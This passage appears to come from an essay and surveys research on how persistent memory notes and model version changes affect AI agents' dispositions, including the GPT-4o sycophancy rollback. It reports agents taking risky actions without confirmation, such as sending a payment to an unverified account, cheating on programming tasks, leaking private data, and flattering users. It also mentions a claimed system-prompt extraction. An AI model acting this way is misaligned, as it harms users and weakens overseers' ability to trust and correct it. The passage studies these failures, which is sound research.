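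Letting a model edit its own weights is even more experimental. The Rio Times reported one such experiment, which has not been replicated. Cursor, by contrast, chooses the rewards and can refuse to release a version.

### Notes that outlast a session

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how memory features usually work. Software extracts facts and preferences from past conversations and stores them. When the user makes a new request, it finds stored items that seem related and adds them to the context. Some agents also write their own notes, for instance on how they repaired a program, and load them in later sessions. A summary of a conversation can then affect the agent's behaviour long afterwards, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore describes summarisation as becoming a way of writing state.

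Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, measured how much such notes change behaviour. They had six recent models, five of them versions of Anthropic's Claude, do harmless tasks and write notes. They then gave each model a different task in a fresh session, with or without its notes. The right behaviour on the new task should not have depended on the notes.

| Content of the earlier session | Later behaviour | Model | Without notes | With notes |
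|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks the agent to stop confirming small chores | Takes a risky action without checking | Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 66–81% |
| The same | The same | Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 35–58% |
| User in distress asks for kindness | Prefers the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| User complains of feedback that missed errors | Finds flaws in a sound argument | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
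| Agent correctly updates outdated tests | Cheats on impossible programming tasks | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| The same | The same | Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

In one simulation, a user told an agent during a clean-up that it didn't need to check with them. The agent made a note not to ask for confirmation, and later sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. By the team's rubric, 93% of 599 such notes were broader than the user's instruction. Agents given the full transcript of the earlier session instead of their own notes usually took fewer risky actions, but still far more than agents with no memory.

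Liang and colleagues designed the risky scenarios to bring out harm, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But other teams have found related effects with different methods. *MemSyco-Bench* uses factual questions that follow conversations in which the user mentioned something misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave answers that favoured the user's view 19% of the time without memory, and 32% to 43% of the time across seven memory systems. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports a similar rise in average sycophancy, from 19% to between 37% and 45%.

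The content of the memories matters, not only their presence. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored either neutral facts or traits such as impatience and thrift, then had agents choose settings for tasks where those traits were irrelevant. Agents chose worse settings in 38% to 83% of cases with the stored traits, but only 5% to 12% with neutral facts. There is also some evidence from real use. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) collected two weeks of context from 38 users. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

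In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents decide what to save. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user pressed a dubious claim, such as that discarding belongings is never right, and then asked neutral questions in a new chat. Across 16 models, later answers relied on the claim in 68% of runs when the agent had saved it and 36% when it hadn't, averaged over four measures.

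An agent that saves a claim may already be more inclined to accept it, so the note may not have caused the whole gap. The gap was still 28 points between runs of the same task, though the same inclination could explain part of that. Users may undo little of the effect by taking back the claim in conversation. With one model, doing so lowered the failure rate from 36% to 34%, while asking the agent to correct or delete its note lowered it to 30%.

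### Does the influence build up?

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) first had an agent with memory work through 1,867 emails from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's violations, such as leaking private information, increased over time. Violations by an agent without memory also increased, which the team attributes to changes in the emails as Enron neared collapse. Without the second agent, the increase would have looked like an effect of memory.

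After every 200 messages, the team then ran the same 40 requests on an agent with a copy of the memory and on an agent with no memory. Violations caused by memory generally became more common as the memory grew. In two sets of invented office messages, their rate reached 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for one that favoured recent messages. Shuffling the messages did not remove the trend, so the amount stored seems to matter more than its order.

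These requests were a stress test, because at least one memory design had already failed on each of them in a pilot. A random sample showed the same upward trend at lower rates. By contrast, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found abrupt declines in safety during 100 simulated rounds of customer service, and gives the example of an agent that offered refunds nobody had requested.

All these studies compare a finished model with and without memory. They don't compare it with a copy that lacks a particular piece of training, so they can't show how much of that training's effect survives. Suppose a copy of Sonnet 4.6 without safety training took the risky action 90% of the time, with or without notes. Notes would then reduce the effect of the safety training from about 90 percentage points to between 9 and 24. But notes might make the copy without safety training worse too. In OpenAI's experiment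 with harmful characters, bad context made the effect of training larger.

Memory mainly restores the influence of the environment. Without saved notes, a bad context affects a single session, but notes can bring it back in every later one. An agent that writes its own notes also helps create its later environment, so c in Dickens's equations is no longer close to zero between sessions.

Stored memories can also interfere with one another. Xiang and colleagues tested whether a small model could follow a user's new preference after the user had changed it. The model used a memory system called Mem0, and it answered correctly 53% of the time when Mem0 retrieved only the new preference and 26% of the time when Mem0 retrieved both the old and the new. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different questions. Unlike interference in the weights, this problem disappears if someone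 deletes the old entry.

### New weights under an old name

A disposition can last without fading in one version of a model and be missing from the next, just as a clerk trained to double-check invoices may be replaced by one who doesn't. But unlike a new employee, a new model can receive all of its predecessor's training data.

A disposition can carry over to a new version of a model in several ways. The developer can continue training the old weights, though interference may damage the disposition. The developer can also return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the relevant training, or train the new model on the old one's answers. OpenAI says its post-training starts with a pretrained base model and uses example responses written by people or by existing models. Responses from an existing model could pass on traits such as honesty or flattery.

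Cursor's Composer 2.5 shows why a new model's starting point matters. Cursor built it on the same public checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and changed its communication style. That checkpoint contains nothing Composer 2 learned from Cursor's training. If Cursor started from that checkpoint again instead of continuing from Composer 2, it had to reteach any disposition it wanted to keep, or pass it on through data.

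When a model is replaced, its successor can also catch up with a specially trained copy of the older model. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 relied on users' dubious claims in 71% of runs with one agent program, while its successor, GPT-6 Sol, did so in 15%. If a developer had trained one copy of GPT-5.5 to resist such claims, that copy might have lost its advantage without getting worse, because users would have moved to a new model that was just as good.

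### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that changed one of the model's dispositions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had released five major updates under the GPT-4o name since May 2024, each with new post-training. The April version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

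OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In effect, training had started to reward the model for pleasing people.

The tests before release did not prevent this. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial of the new version seemed to like it. But the trial measured success partly by the same thumbs-up ratings now used in training, so it was poorly suited to detecting flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

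This looks like interference, with new training overwriting an earlier restraint, but OpenAI's account doesn't rule out another explanation. The April version may have started again from the base model, and the new training may have taught the restraint less well. Users would see the same result, but nothing would have been overwritten, because those weights had never contained the old behaviour.

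By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem quickly, and on Monday it began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Loading the stored weights exactly restores the model's earlier response to any given context, which no intervention on a person can do.

Rolling back a model's weights may not restore everything about the product. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences between them. If he was right, some of the change in behaviour users saw may have come from the prompt. OpenAI could separate the effects of the weights from those of the prompt by running both sets of weights with the same prompt.

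Saved memories would also survive a rollback. OpenAI says that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general increase. Suppose the April version had agreed with a user that they were a neglected genius and saved this as a fact. After the rollback, the note would still be in the restored model's context, and the model might keep flattering the user even though its weights were those of the earlier version.
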